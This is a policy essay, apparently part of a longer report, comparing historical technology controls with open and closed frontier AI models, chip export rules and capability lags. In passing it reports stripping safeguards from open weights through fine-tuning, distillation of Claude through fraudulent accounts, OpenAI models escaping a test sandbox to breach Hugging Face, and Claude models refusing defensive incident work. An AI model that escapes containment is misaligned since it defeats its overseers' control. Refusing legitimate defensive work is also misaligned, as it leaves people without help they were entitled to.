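Both governments can also control the hardware. American rules have restricted sales of advanced AI chips to China since October 2022, but Chinese companies could still rent the same chips in data centres in other countries. A Commerce Department rule that took effect on November 19, 2026, tries to close this gap by requiring a licence for advanced chips that go into data centres supplying significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to a summary by the law firm Morrison Foerster. Because the licence applies to the chips, the department does not have to argue, as it did in June, that using a computer remotely is an export.

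| What the government controls | Measure | Whom it can stop | Who escapes it |
|---|---|---|---|
| A hosted service | American order of June 2026 | Every customer, almost at once | Users of foreign services and open weights |
| Unpublished weights | American framework of 2025, never enforced; China's draft | The developer | Thieves, and rivals who distil the model through its API |
| Published weights | American purchasing ban and disclosure plan | Users who want to obey the law or avoid embarrassment | Anyone else with a copy |
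| Chips | American licences, extended in November 2026 | Developers planning large models | Owners of chips already installed, smugglers, buyers of Chinese chips |

Chip controls work slowly, but they affect the cost of training a model, which free copying does not remove. Publishing K3.1 Pro's weights gave other companies the finished model but not the means to train its successor. Liang Wenfeng, DeepSeek's founder, told investors in May that China had only 5 percent of America's computing power and was two years behind as a result. That is a much larger gap than the measured lag of open models suggests. Liang also said that it takes four Huawei chips to match one of Nvidia's.

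The Business Times reported in November, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses all access to foreign data centres. Chinese chip makers are trying to shorten that delay. They also benefit from open releases, because a Huawei engineer can adapt a chip to a model with public weights without needing an American licence.

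## What decided the earlier contests

The American and Chinese governments are still finding out which layers of AI they can control, but the six older contests have run long enough to compare. The table covers the same five questions for each, with more than one row for a technology if some of its layers opened and others stayed closed.

| Case and layer | What the controller could withhold | Cost of copying; cost of independent work | Suppliers beyond its reach | Who gained from openness, and who paid | Harm from spread; could anyone undo it? | Result |
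|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption: methods and free programs | Information | Nothing; a few experts | Many | Users gained; academics and volunteers did the work | Lost intelligence; no | Open from 1976 |
| Encryption: mass-market products | American companies' exports | Nothing; moderate | Many, but few good substitutes at first | Online shops and software companies | Lost intelligence; no | Closed until 2000 |
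| Unix and Linux on servers | Information | Nothing; years of work | Berkeley, then volunteers | Makers of servers and chips gained and paid | Slight | Open |
| Windows on desktops | Source code, and compatibility with existing programs | Nothing; years of work | Linux | Users would gain; few companies had reason to pay | Slight | Closed |
| Google's app store | A service | Impossible; very high | Amazon, Chinese companies | Rival phone makers | Slight | Closed |
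| Network protocols | Information | Nothing; moderate | Many | Researchers gained; ARPA paid | Slight at first | Open |
| Online services | A service, and its users' contacts | Impossible; very high | Many, without the contacts | Rivals and users | Slight | Mostly closed |
| GSM specifications | Patent rights | Nothing; high | None in the main markets | Phone makers, who paid royalties | Slight | Open to read, licensed to use |
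| GSM ciphers | Information | Nothing; some expert work | Every phone contained them | Customers gained; researchers did the work | Eavesdropping; no | Secret for about ten years |
| Genetic sequences | Information | Nothing; modest | Many | Researchers gained; public grants paid | Possible epidemics; no | Open |
| DNA orders | A service | A fee for every order; a laboratory machine | Some | Buyers gained speed; suppliers saved on checks | Possible epidemics; suppliers can refuse the next order | Partly closed, and tightening |
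| Nuclear designs | Information | Nothing; three physicists for a basic design | Several governments | Other governments | Mass killing; no | Escaped |
| Fissile material | A material | Impossible; large plants | Several governments | Other governments | Mass killing; a few states gave it up | Mostly closed |

### Which answers separate the results

What the controller could withhold best explains how these contests ended. In four rows it was a service or a material, and none of those four layers has fully opened. Google can keep its app store off the next phone, for example, and a DNA company can refuse the next order. In six rows the controller had only information, and all six reached outsiders, although GSM's ciphers took about ten years. Nobody could take PGP back once people had copies. In the other three rows, the controller had something besides secrecy to rely on. Microsoft had a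 network effect, the owners of GSM patents could go to court, and the US government could punish American software companies.

Vermeer (2024), in *Historical Analogues That Can Inform AI Governance*, a study for the research organisation RAND, compared nuclear technology, the internet, encryption and genetic engineering, and also found physical assets much easier to govern than knowledge. Of the four, Vermeer counts only encryption as lacking physical assets that a government could control. Physical assets make control possible, but somebody also has to want it. The internet had cables and exchanges, but the American government chose to hand control of the technology to private organisations.

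Information that became public came into wide use only when someone gained enough from the open version to pay for it. Server makers paid for Linux and ARPA paid for TCP/IP, but desktop Linux and encrypted email had no comparable sponsor in the 1990s.

The other three answers distinguish the outcomes less well. Ease of copying mostly repeats the first answer, since information is easy to copy and uranium is not. Suppliers beyond the controller's reach existed in almost every case, so their quality mattered more than their number. The National Research Council looked at brochures for foreign encryption products in 1996 and found a British program that accepted a one-character key. Another foreign manual suggested "billbum" as a possible key for a user named Bill. Critics of the export controls cited a survey that counted foreign encryption products, but its compilers had obtained copies of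 fewer than a tenth of them.

Danger did not decide the result either. Nuclear designs and the 1918 influenza sequence got out, while Windows and chat services stayed closed even though they threatened no lives. Danger did affect how hard governments tried to control a technology, and it probably explains why they kept trying with uranium for eight decades.

Vermeer gives more weight to agreement among the people who must obey the rules. In the 1970s, biologists who were worried about combining DNA from different organisms stopped some experiments voluntarily, and researchers in universities and industry everywhere observed the pause. Going by the table, the pause should have failed, because the controller could not withhold anything. But the group was small, the pause was temporary, and the members agreed on the risk. In 2018, when many more people had the skills, a Chinese scientist announced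 the first babies with edited genes despite his country's rules.

It is also hard to tell when the two sides have agreed. Around 1980 a committee of American academics proposed that researchers voluntarily show their cryptography papers to the NSA before publication. Vermeer treats this as an early success for the government. Diffie and Landau (2005), in *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, call it "a dramatic failure", because the agency had hoped for legal power over publication. Diffie was not neutral, since he had co-invented public-key encryption and opposed the controls, but researchers did continue to publish, which supports that judgement.

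### Information always escapes

The most popular general claim is that secrets cannot last. The Defense Science Board (1970), a Pentagon advisory panel whose members included the hydrogen bomb designer Edward Teller, guessed that tightly controlled information stays secret for perhaps five years on average. It advised against counting on more than one year of secrecy for anything vital, and noted that Britain and China had not taken long to develop hydrogen bombs despite elaborate American and Soviet secrecy.

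The first Soviet atomic bomb, tested four years after Hiroshima, fits this estimate. The TETRA radio ciphers do not, because they stayed secret for more than 20 years even though manufacturers in several countries knew them. The difference is probably that the Soviet Union badly wanted the bomb, while few people outside intelligence agencies seem to have tried to extract TETRA's ciphers.

*Security Classification of Information*, a guide that the Federation of American Scientists hosts online, records an older version of the argument. Hanson Baldwin believed that no military secret could last long. Vannevar Bush, who directed American wartime research, replied that the United States had spent years developing a way to detect submarines with pulses and had kept it secret, which helped it greatly in the Second World War.

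The guide also estimates that the risk of a leak through spies rises in proportion to the number of people who know a secret, while the risk from careless conversation rises roughly with the square of that number, because the number of pairs who might talk grows that way. Doubling a project from 100 people to 200 would therefore double the risk from spies and roughly quadruple the risk from careless conversation.

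Losing control of research matters less when a government can still control deployment. Diffie and Landau conclude that the American government could not control encryption research but did control the deployment of encryption for forty of the fifty years it tried.

### Openness wins once a technology is a shared commodity

Murdock (2005) argues in *Open Source and the Commoditization of Software* that every successful industry's product eventually becomes a commodity, because success attracts cheaper competitors. Asay adds in *Open Source and the Commodity Urge* that open source speeds this up in software. Servers fit the claim well, since customers wanted a common operating system that no rival owned.

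Personal computers are an exception to this pattern. Many manufacturers made interchangeable PCs, but that made Windows more valuable, because every cheap PC needed an operating system that ran the usual programs. Synthetic DNA is a clearer exception, because the United States tightened its rules on buying it even though its price fell about fiftyfold in two decades.

The claim that openness wins among commodities can also become true by definition, if people call an operating system a commodity only after a free one has taken over. A fair test needs a sign that appears earlier, such as customers treating several suppliers' products as interchangeable. By that test, desktop operating systems never became a commodity, because customers could not change supplier without losing their programs.

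### Wu's cycle

Tim Wu, a law professor at Columbia University, argued in *The Master Switch* (2010) that open information industries close over time. Harvard Law School's *Tim Wu looks at the rise and fall of information empires* quotes a talk in which Wu described these industries as "cycling between periods of great openness and entrepreneurial activity" and periods of consolidation. The American Prospect (2011) summarises the book as arguing that the resulting empire also comes under attack in time.

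Unix went through most of this cycle. Universities exchanged its code freely in the 1970s, AT&T closed it in the 1980s, and BSD and Linux then ended AT&T's control. Google's chat service also went from open to closed when Google abandoned its open protocol in 2013.

Encryption moved from a state monopoly to open standards and has stayed open for more than 25 years. TCP/IP has been open since the ARPANET adopted it in 1983, although large companies have built closed services on top of it. Linux has lasted 34 years under a licence that forbids anyone to distribute a closed version. Wu's pattern of open systems becoming closed describes services better than protocols or licensed code, because a service has an owner who can change the terms.

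Wu's cycle is hard to refute because any open industry might be about to close and any closed one might be about to come under attack. It would need rough dates to count as a forecast. A journal review, also titled *The Master Switch*, criticises Wu for emphasising the decisions of powerful men over market forces, economies of scale and technology. The six cases give Wu some support, since Torvalds's choice of the GNU licence in 1992 was one person's decision and limited what every later company could do with Linux.

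### Christensen's shifting profits

Clayton Christensen of Harvard Business School had a different explanation of where control goes. According to *OSBC2004* (2004), notes on his talk at an open source conference in March 2004, he said companies earn attractive profits at the stage where parts still need special work to fit together. Once standard connections let anyone assemble the product, assembly pays little and the component makers earn the money. He warned companies against aiming for today's profitable stage, because the profits would have moved by the time they got there.

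Phones twice combined an open layer with one that a company controlled. Anyone could read the 3G standards, but Qualcomm earned its money from the chips and patents that 3G phones needed. Google later made the Android operating system free but kept control of the app store. The essay *Laws of Tech* describes companies deliberately making one layer cheap while keeping a near-monopoly in the next.

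Open RAN is a counterexample so far, because most mobile operators still buy their radios and computers together even though the specification for connecting them is public. Christensen could answer that the parts do not yet fit together easily enough. Nuclear weapons are a harder case, because control did not move to fissile material after the designs leaked. The American government had already claimed ownership of the material in 1946, three years before the first Soviet test, so a later layer can be a chokepoint even if nobody has opened the earlier one.

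Christensen's claim also holds up better for profit than for control. Having an open server operating system helped cloud companies earn enormous sums, but a customer unhappy with one company can move Linux programs to another.

### A few famous cases

Six cases are a small sample, and people remember these six because they were fought over in public. A secret that is kept completely causes no public fight, so the famous cases make technology seem to escape control more often than it does. GCHQ, for example, found public-key encryption before the Americans who published it and said nothing for more than 20 years. If it had never disclosed this, historians would have one fewer example of a secret that held.

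Political scientists call this selection bias. Geddes, in *How the Cases You Choose Affect the Answers You Get*, retested three well-known studies that included only cases with the outcome being explained. When she chose cases without regard to the outcome, the conclusions changed. The six contests are less prone to this bias because they include both outcomes. But Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, a review of 43 works, repeats two warnings that apply to all six contests. We can never observe what would have happened otherwise, and a single nuclear age is a sample of one.

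*Insights and Pitfalls*, an article on selection bias in case studies, observes that critics often get stuck disagreeing over the outcome itself. The claim that openness won invites the same dispute, because the answer depends on the date. Someone comparing these technologies in 1990 would have found AT&T selling Unix licences, governments ordering OSI, GSM's ciphers secret and strong encryption on the munitions list, and might well have concluded that control usually wins. Ten years later, the same person would have reached the opposite conclusion about all four.

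Pluemper, Troeger and Neumayer (2019) used simulations to show that how reliable small comparisons are depends heavily on the rule for choosing cases. Comparing two layers of one technology is one of the better options, because the country, the decade and often the controller stay the same. Servers and desktops differed mainly in who would pay and in how much customers depended on existing programs. Genetic sequences and DNA orders differed mainly in whether somebody had to supply something each time. But layers influence one another, so the 13 rows are not 13 independent cases.

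The main findings hold when either encryption or mobile telephony is left out of the comparison. Controllers keep control of what they have to keep supplying, open versions spread when somebody gains by paying for them, and how dangerous a technology is does not decide the outcome. These findings also hold without computer networks, but the evidence for the one about who pays then comes almost entirely from Linux.

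Excluding operating systems weakens the conclusions more, because the contrast between servers and desktops is the best evidence that a sponsor matters. Without it, ARPA's support for TCP/IP is the only strong example. If gene synthesis is excluded, the claim about danger depends on nuclear weapons alone, since no other case involved a comparable threat to life.

Leaving out nuclear weapons would weaken the findings more than leaving out any other case. It is the only case that involves a scarce material and the only one in which governments have largely held back a dangerous technology for 81 years. Without it, the first finding would concern only services. DNA screening is the only one of those services whose failure could kill many people, and nobody knows whether it has ever stopped a determined attacker.

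The claim that information escapes holds whichever case is left out, as long as it is limited to information that capable people want. Leaving out operating systems removes some of the best examples for both Wu's thesis and Christensen's, and neither thesis fits all the remaining cases.

### How long closure lasted

Some of the failed controls lasted for decades, and their owners benefited in the meantime.

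| Closure | How long it lasted | What the controller gained | Who bore the cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| American nuclear monopoly | 4 years | Time as the only nuclear power | American researchers, who worked under secrecy rules |
| AT&T's ban on outside equipment | Almost 20 years after the first challenge | Income from renting its own equipment | Customers with slow or expensive modems |
| Strong encryption in exported products | 24 years after Diffie and Hellman's paper | Readable messages, and advance knowledge of products | Software companies and their customers |
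| AT&T's commercial Unix | About 10 years | Licence fees | Universities and rival manufacturers |
| GSM ciphers | About 10 years | Easier eavesdropping for agencies that knew the weaknesses | Mobile customers |
| H5N1 research papers | About 6 months | Time for a second review | Influenza researchers |

FAS calls the time a secret delays an adversary "lead time", and measures it from when the adversary would have got the information without secrecy. If information would have spread within a year anyway, keeping it secret for five years gains only four. The Defense Science Board added that any lead is temporary unless another advance follows, and that secrecy can slow the next advance by keeping out useful criticism.

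As a simplified example, suppose rivals need one year to copy a published design and four to match a secret one. The owner needs three years to produce its next design if it works openly and five if it works secretly. It therefore leads for one year in every three with openness and four in every five with secrecy. After 15 years, though, it will have produced five new designs by working openly but only three by working secretly. Secrecy suits an owner who cares more about staying ahead of one rival than about how good the technology becomes.

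The board thought the United States had seen the second effect, and credited the release of wartime research in 1946 with greatly increasing the American lead in microwave electronics and computers. It also suspected that classification sometimes kept information from friends more effectively than from enemies. It thought the Pentagon could classify perhaps 90 percent less scientific and technical information.

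The delay in the spread of encryption helped the NSA more than the fate of PGP suggests. Diffie and Landau explain that an interception system has a fraction of a second to decide whether to record a message. When few people encrypt, encrypted messages stand out and the agency can record them. When many do, even with weak keys, there are too many to store. Keeping encryption out of ordinary products therefore protected the agency's ability to sort the world's messages, and a few thousand PGP users did little to weaken it.

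That value declined before the controls ended. *NSA's Efforts to Secure Private Sector Telecommunications Infrastructure* (2015) reports that from the mid-1990s the agency began helping protect American private networks, even though the same protection could help its targets. Diffie and Landau add that the armed forces wanted to buy cheap commercial software with good security, which manufacturers would not build if they could not export it. The 2000 rules also kept stricter controls where the government valued them most, on products for protecting large communications systems, a main target of American interception.

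Nuclear controls may have produced the longest delay, but their contribution is the hardest to measure. A review published by ISSF, a forum for scholars of international security, cites figures from a book by the political scientist Jacques Hymans. All seven countries that tried to build a bomb between the 1940s and the 1960s succeeded, in seven years on average. Only three of the ten countries that have tried since 1970 have succeeded, in 17 years on average.

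Kemp (2014), in *The Nonproliferation Emperor Has No Clothes*, doubts that restricting technology explains this. The basic centrifuge dates from the 1960s, and countries' engineering has steadily improved since. According to Nextgov's *Expert* (2014), Kemp found that access to the technology stopped being a constraint in the 1970s and 1980s, and that 14 countries had acquired centrifuges with few people and little equipment. If so, building a bomb should have become faster.

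The two findings are compatible if something other than technology slowed the later countries. The early countries included the richest and best-organised states in the world, while several of the later ones had weak institutions and had to hide their work from inspectors. Secrecy slows a programme, which gives other governments longer to discover it and press for its cancellation, as the United States did in Taiwan. The treaty and its inspections therefore account for some of the ten extra years, but nobody has been able to separate their effect from that of the differences between the countries.

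## How frontier AI differs from the earlier technologies

In July 2024 Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's chief executive, published a letter arguing that open AI models would overtake closed ones, as Linux had overtaken the commercial versions of Unix. He also predicted that future Llama models would become the most advanced in the industry, which Nobel, Rozenshtein and Sharma (2024) called bold but plausible in *Open-Access AI*. That prediction failed, and in April 2026 Meta's strongest model was available only through an API. The broader claim about open models survived because Chinese companies took over Meta's role.

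Others expect controls on AI to fail as the encryption controls did. R Street's *Model Panic*, a 2026 essay from a free-market think tank, argues that officials should ask whether restricting one supplier controls an ability or only decides who can get it easily. Coin Center's *America Should Out-Open China*, a newsletter from a group that defends cryptocurrency, compares closed models that refuse security work to the Clipper chip, since criminals would never have chosen encryption that the police could open. Weeraman (2026), in *Because We Can*, describes ordering the OpenBSD operating system from Sri Lanka about 25 years ago and receiving with it a T-shirt that had a cipher's source code printed on the back. Weeraman argues that the old controls bound only American sellers and their foreign customers, and sees the June 2026 order on Anthropic's models as the same doctrine.

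R Street's main evidence is Claude Mythos, which Anthropic gave only to selected organisations in April 2026 so that defenders could repair their software first. Within weeks, the security companies Vidoc and Aisle reported comparable results on the same programs, using several older open-weight models in parallel. But they had an advantage, because Anthropic had already announced that those programs contained serious flaws. The Livermore physicists who designed a bomb in the 1960s also knew beforehand that it was possible. Finding a flaw is also easier than writing an attack that uses it. In the British and American tests with known flaws in Chrome, the best closed models turned about half of the flaws into working attacks, while Kimi K3 didn't produce any. The ability to find flaws seems to have spread quickly, and faster than the ability to exploit them.

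### Who pays for training

Thousands of programmers could each write a small piece of Linux in their spare time, but volunteers cannot divide up the training of a leading AI model, because it is a single job that occupies tens of thousands of chips for weeks. Most countries cannot train one either. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites estimates that the United States has about three quarters of the world's AI supercomputer performance and China about 15 percent. Only 30 countries have public cloud centres that rent out the necessary kind of chip.

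Dean Ball, a former White House adviser who works on strategy at OpenAI, argued in July 2026 that open weights discourage investment in the next generation of models, and that a world of open weights would end in "full AI communism", with the state providing AI. Coin Center replies that the internet also required huge investments in cables, data centres and routers, yet its protocols stayed open and investors made money from services. Stout (2026), in *Open Models, Closed Minds*, adds that customers will keep paying for the newest models if they value them, and that if they do not, the extra price was not worth it.

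The internet comparison is weaker than it looks. The internet's protocols were cheap to design, while the cables were expensive and their owners charged for using them. An open-weight developer gives away the expensive part, the trained model. Stout also overlooks customers who would benefit from a better model but will wait three months for a cheaper one that matches it. Waiting is sensible for each of them, but if enough of them wait, nobody may be able to fund the next model.

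A company that sells complements could fund open models, as IBM funded Linux development, but it would need far more extra sales than IBM did to recover the money. Suppose a cloud company releases two open models a year at $500 million each and keeps 25 cents of every dollar it earns from running them. It needs $4 billion a year in extra sales to recover the $1 billion. If rivals run the same free models and it gets only a quarter of the business, customers have to spend $16 billion a year on those models in total. At the same margin, IBM could recover the perhaps $300 million it paid its Linux developers from $1.2 billion of extra sales, a small amount for a company with more than $80 billion in revenue. Moonshot reduces the problem by charging companies that resell its model.

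Coin Center credits Jon Stokes with the strongest version of the leading laboratories' argument, that cheap open models could leave some laboratories unable to fund their next training run from sales. Coin Center answers that someone else will fund it. The history of Linux and TCP/IP supports that answer for projects costing millions of dollars, but nobody in the earlier contests had to give away something that cost hundreds of millions and replace it within months.

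Demand for open models is at least real. In August, Cloutier and colleagues judged that GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the programming jobs that had made Anthropic rich, whereas nobody had used DeepSeek's R1 for work of much economic value. They also reported widespread fear that models would become a commodity, which would be disastrous for the leading labs' profit margins.

### Weights and source code

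Nobel and colleagues argue that AI models lack the two customs that made open source software work. One is the patch, a change that outsiders can propose to the shared code. Programmers write source code to be read, so a stranger can find and correct the lines that cause a fault. Intel and AMD write the parts of Linux that support their own chips, and every user gets the result. Outsiders cannot improve weights this way, because nobody can reliably predict how changing them will affect the rest of the model's behaviour without understanding and experimenting with the training data.

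The other custom is forking, which means building a separate version from existing source code. Apple could build its own operating system from Berkeley and GNU code because it had the source. No engineer outside Meta could have turned Llama 2 into Llama 3, because Meta did not release the training data. Nobody can reconstruct that data from the weights, because training discards much of the information in it. Anyone who has adapted a model also has to repeat the work on the new model when its developer releases a better one.

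The missing data also makes faults harder to trace. Nobel and colleagues mention the suggestion that models overuse the word "delve" because their training text contained a lot of formal Nigerian English. Outsiders can observe the habit but can only guess at its cause. Because weights differ from source code, their legal status as speech is also unsettled. *A First Amendment Approach to Regulating AI Model Weights* (Vagle, 2026) nevertheless recommends building First Amendment protections into any licensing system.

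Some developers release their training data and code as well as their model weights. *Open Language Models* (Lambert, 2026) lists four families of such models: Pythia, OLMo, SmolLM and Marin. A Swiss public consortium has released a national model in the same way. These projects show that true forks of AI models are possible, but their models are not at the frontier. Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026) found that none of 16 notable open releases included the account of training data that the Open Source Initiative's definition requires.

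Outsiders can also do more with weights alone than Nobel and colleagues suggest. Nvidia made a compressed version of GLM-5.2 that runs faster, and Anysphere built a commercial programming model on Kimi. A New Zealand broadcaster builds speech models for te reo Māori, for which there is no commercial market. Distillation can transfer much of a model's ability to a model with a different design, although Nobel and colleagues wrote that nobody can change a model's basic design using only its weights.

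Their point about patches is stronger. Each change merged into Linux improved the version everybody shared, but companies can adapt Kimi without improving Moonshot's next model. Moonshot's customers also lack the protection that the right to fork gave companies using Linux. They can keep the model they have, but they cannot produce its successor if Moonshot raises its fees or stops publishing models.

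The Linux comparison does fit how companies adopt open models. In Mozilla's survey of developers, 79 percent used open models and 71 percent used closed ones, but open models were 12 percentage points less likely to reach production. Respondents complained more often about the cost of computing (27 percent) and the difficulty of running the models (23 percent) than about the models' quality (17 percent). Linux had similar trouble in the late 1990s, before IBM and others paid to make it suitable for large businesses.

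### Copying, imitating and running a model

Anyone can copy published weights, and a competitor can partly imitate even an unpublished model. On July 22, 2026, the White House science adviser, Michael Kratsios, said the government had information that Moonshot had built Kimi K3 by distilling Anthropic's Fable on an industrial scale, using restricted Nvidia servers in Thailand. Anthropic had reported that three Chinese laboratories, including Moonshot, collected more than 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, few enough for many of the accounts to look like those of ordinary programmers.

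Stout concludes that developers should police their APIs, because they can see payments, suspicious connections and patterns of questions long before a regulator can. This could slow distillation but not end it, because a model has to answer its customers and every answer reveals something about its ability. GSM's designers faced a similar problem because every phone contained the ciphers they wanted to keep secret. Still, distillation is a shortcut that produces an incomplete copy, and the imitator needs chips to train the student model.

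Hardware is another important difference between AI and encryption. PGP ran on an ordinary home computer, whereas Kimi K3's weights take up 1.56 terabytes, so just holding them in memory would require 49 graphics cards with 32 gigabytes each. Other open models are small enough for a personal device, as Hedlin (2026) points out in *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety*, but they are less capable. Mozilla found that the best open model that could run on one server scored ten points below the top model on a leading index, and the best that could run on one chip scored 23 below.

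This barrier does not last long for any given level of ability. Gomes cites figures showing that the price of running a model as good as GPT-3.5 fell more than 280-fold between November 2022 and October 2024, which means it halved about every three months. Mozilla's figures imply that the price of running a model as good as GPT-4 halved only every seven or eight months. If the hardware needed for a given ability shrank as fast as these prices fell, a model as capable as Kimi K3 would run on one of those graphics cards in 16 months to three and a half years. Much of the improvement would come from new, smaller models. Hardware prices fell by only about 30 percent a year, so the cost of running the K3 file people have already downloaded will fall much more slowly.

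Chips are also a weaker chokepoint than plutonium because ordinary businesses buy them in large numbers and rent them by the hour. A government can track the huge orders needed for training more easily than it can track a criminal renting a few servers with a stolen credit card.

### Harm that nobody can recall

Companies train their models to refuse dangerous requests, but anyone with the weights can remove this training. Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, in *Can open-weight models ever be safe?*, report that Hugging Face hosts thousands of models with their safeguards removed. OpenAI delayed its gpt-oss models in 2025 to test for this problem. It trained them to perform malicious tasks, concluded that they were not substantially more dangerous than existing models, and released them. Hundreds of versions without safeguards followed. Within weeks, DeepSeek and Alibaba released models of similar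 ability without presenting comparable tests.

*Beyond the Binary*, by the same three researchers, describes evidence that users can also accidentally weaken a model's safeguards through ordinary fine-tuning, and that standard tests often miss the change.

Gomes replies that closed models have the same weakness whenever the developer lets customers fine-tune them. In one experiment, researchers removed GPT-3.5 Turbo's safeguards through OpenAI's own API with ten examples, for less than 20 cents. Gomes also argues that restricting open weights moves their users to informal channels and unsupervised providers. The experiment shows that closing the weights is not enough to protect a model's safeguards, but an API's owner can inspect the training examples, block the customer and repair the safeguards, none of which the publisher of an open model can do.

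Open weights can help defenders, as an incident in July 2026 showed. OpenAI was testing its models' hacking ability when they escaped from their isolated environment and broke into Hugging Face's servers. Brookings' *Why open-weight models are crucial for American AI leadership* (2026) describes the investigation. Hugging Face first turned to Claude Opus and Fable, but they refused much of the work because their safeguards treated analyzing an attack like launching one. The company then ran Nvidia's version of GLM-5.2, an open-weight model, on its own computers, so the stolen passwords and attack data did not have to leave the company.

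Coin Center takes this incident as proof that safety rules hurt defenders more than attackers. It is good evidence that refusals can hurt defenders at a critical moment, and the intrusion shows that closed weights do not guarantee a contained model. But closed developers could relax refusals for security teams whose identity they have checked, although a small company under attack might not have time to apply. R Street reports that hackers on Russian-language sites were discussing how to remove GLM-5.2's safeguards within weeks of its release. The model was therefore useful to the defenders and attractive to attackers, and one incident cannot show which side gains more.

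Encryption is the least helpful precedent here. It mainly protects the person who uses it, although ransomware gangs also use it to lock their victims' files. The government's main complaint was that it could no longer read certain messages. People can use a model that is good at hacking to attack others directly, but they can also use it to find flaws to repair. A software company can then send a repair to millions of computers in a day. Whether defenders benefit overall depends on how quickly people install the repairs.

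Biology has no equivalent of a software update. Vaccines take months to develop and manufacture, even when everything goes well, so a defender with the same model as an attacker is still at a disadvantage. However, a person who wants to make a virus usually needs physical DNA, which a supplier can refuse to sell, whereas a hacker needs only a computer and an internet connection. Özcan and colleagues want stricter screening of DNA orders as AI makes expert knowledge easier to get.

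### What a lag is worth

The value of being three months ahead depends on how much models improve in three months. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models, measures their ability by a time horizon, which is how long a skilled person would need to do the tasks that a model completes 50% of the time. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that the horizon is doubling about every 3.6 months and that the best public models have reached 27 hours on new, harder tasks.

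If a model is L days behind the leader and the horizon doubles every D days, the leader can do tasks 2^(L/D) times as long. By Raschka's measure, the best open model was 93 days behind on December 3, which gives a factor of about 1.8 with a doubling time of 110 days. Amazon's Ergo, the best American open model, was 177 days behind, which gives a factor of about 3.1. With the leader at 27 hours, the two open models would have horizons of roughly 15 and 9 hours.

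The table repeats the calculation for other rates of progress. Its last column uses the eight-month lag that the US government's testers measured for DeepSeek V4 Pro.

| Time for the horizon to double | 93-day lag | 177-day lag | 8-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 months (if real work improves much more slowly than tests) | 1.2 | 1.4 | 1.6 |
| 7 months (METR's first estimate, for 2019 to 2025) | 1.4 | 1.8 | 2.2 |
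| 5.5 months (Mozilla's estimate for closed models) | 1.5 | 2.1 | 2.7 |
| 3.6 months (METR, November 2026) | 1.8 | 3.1 | 4.7 |
| 1.8 months (if progress becomes twice as fast again) | 3.2 | 9.4 | 22 |

The calculation assumes that a lag measured on a general index also applies to long tasks, and that the horizon grows at a steady rate. It also leaves out unreleased models, and including them would increase the gap. The formula uses only the doubling time, which is more reliable than METR's estimates of the horizons themselves, which could be wrong by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data in several ways and found that the doubling time never changed by as much as 10 percent. A change of that size would put the first factor between 1.7 and 1.9. METR may have timed more skilled people on the harder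 tasks, and this possible bias remains untested.

METR (2026) said in January that the trend was also somewhat sensitive to the choice of tasks. It had timed people on only 5 of its 31 longest tasks and estimated the times for the rest. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) describes weaker results on work that requires judgment. When METR asked models to design new tests of AI, its staff did not consider any of the designs useful. A three-month lead matters little on jobs that neither the leading model nor the one behind it can do.

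The most serious objection comes from Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), which compares METR's trend with data on how staff at OpenAI and Google use AI at work. At an 80 percent success rate, an extrapolation from METR's trend gave the best models a horizon of 26.7 hours in September, 133 times OpenAI's own estimate of about 12 minutes. Naam also found that the horizon in real work was growing much more slowly than forecast. The data cover only those two companies, Anthropic has not published comparable figures, and some of the real tasks may be impossible. But if Naam is right, the first row of the table is closer to the truth for ordinary office work, and a three-month lag hardly matters there.

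Small changes in the estimates can reverse the forecast. In September, Mozilla estimated that the horizon was doubling every 3.9 months for open models and every 5.5 months for closed ones, with closed models about 4.4 months ahead. If both trends continued, open models would catch up in about 11 months. But if closed models doubled their horizon every 3.6 months, METR's newer estimate for the frontier, they would slowly pull away.

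AI may also speed up its own development. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) reports that METR's range was about 1.3 to 3 times, and that METR thought AI's help with research probably accounted for most of the increase. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying it was protecting information that could help other developers.

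If closed developers doubled their pace again while open developers kept their present pace, the lag would grow from 93 days to about four and a half months after half a year and seven and a half months after a full year. By the end of that year, closed models could do tasks about 18 times as long as open models could.

Open developers might speed up too, since they could use their own models for research and distil the new closed ones. Closed developers might also run short of chips for experiments. Davidson (2026) argues in *Updates from METR report* that the recent doubling of speed rules out the strongest claims that computing power limits research, but not a limit that takes effect later. Such a limit would help followers catch up, although developers with more chips would reach it later than Chinese developers with few.

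### If the lag holds, widens or a state closes its models

The earlier contests suggest different outcomes depending on what happens to the lag and to official policy.

| Earlier case | If the lag stays near three months | If the lag widens to a year or more | If one state closes its models |
|---|---|---|---|
| Encryption | Controls mostly burden lawful customers, and businesses press for their repeal | Controls delay ordinary users, because foreign substitutes are worse | Foreign customers go to the other state's suppliers |
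| Operating systems | Cloud and chip companies pay for shared models | Open models do routine work, and closed ones the hardest | Users keep old models but depend on a new sponsor for better ones |
| Computer networks | Tools and habits built around open models make them hard to displace | Companies build closed services that keep their users | Customers move faster than they could leave a network |
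| Mobile telephony | Developers publish models and charge the companies that resell them | Chip makers and owners of the best methods collect most of the profit | Excluded companies keep influencing shared technology, as Huawei did |
| Gene synthesis | Safeguards move to services such as DNA orders | Governments have more time to make screening compulsory | Screening is still necessary, because old copies remain |
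| Nuclear weapons | Knowledge spreads, and chips limit how many can train a model | Chips work as a chokepoint, and theft becomes more tempting | Control fails unless other supplier states join |

With a lag of three months, the table's predictions about encryption are the easiest to test, because something similar has already happened. Z.ai released GLM-5.2 on June 13, the day after the Commerce Department's order led Anthropic to withdraw two models worldwide, and Z.ai's founder publicly lamented the restrictions. If encryption is a good guide, repeated orders like this should lead to more lobbying and eventually looser rules. A serious attack using an open model could have the opposite effect, since no comparable disaster occurred during the encryption dispute. Three months would give governments time to repair software, but not to prepare vaccines for the whole population.

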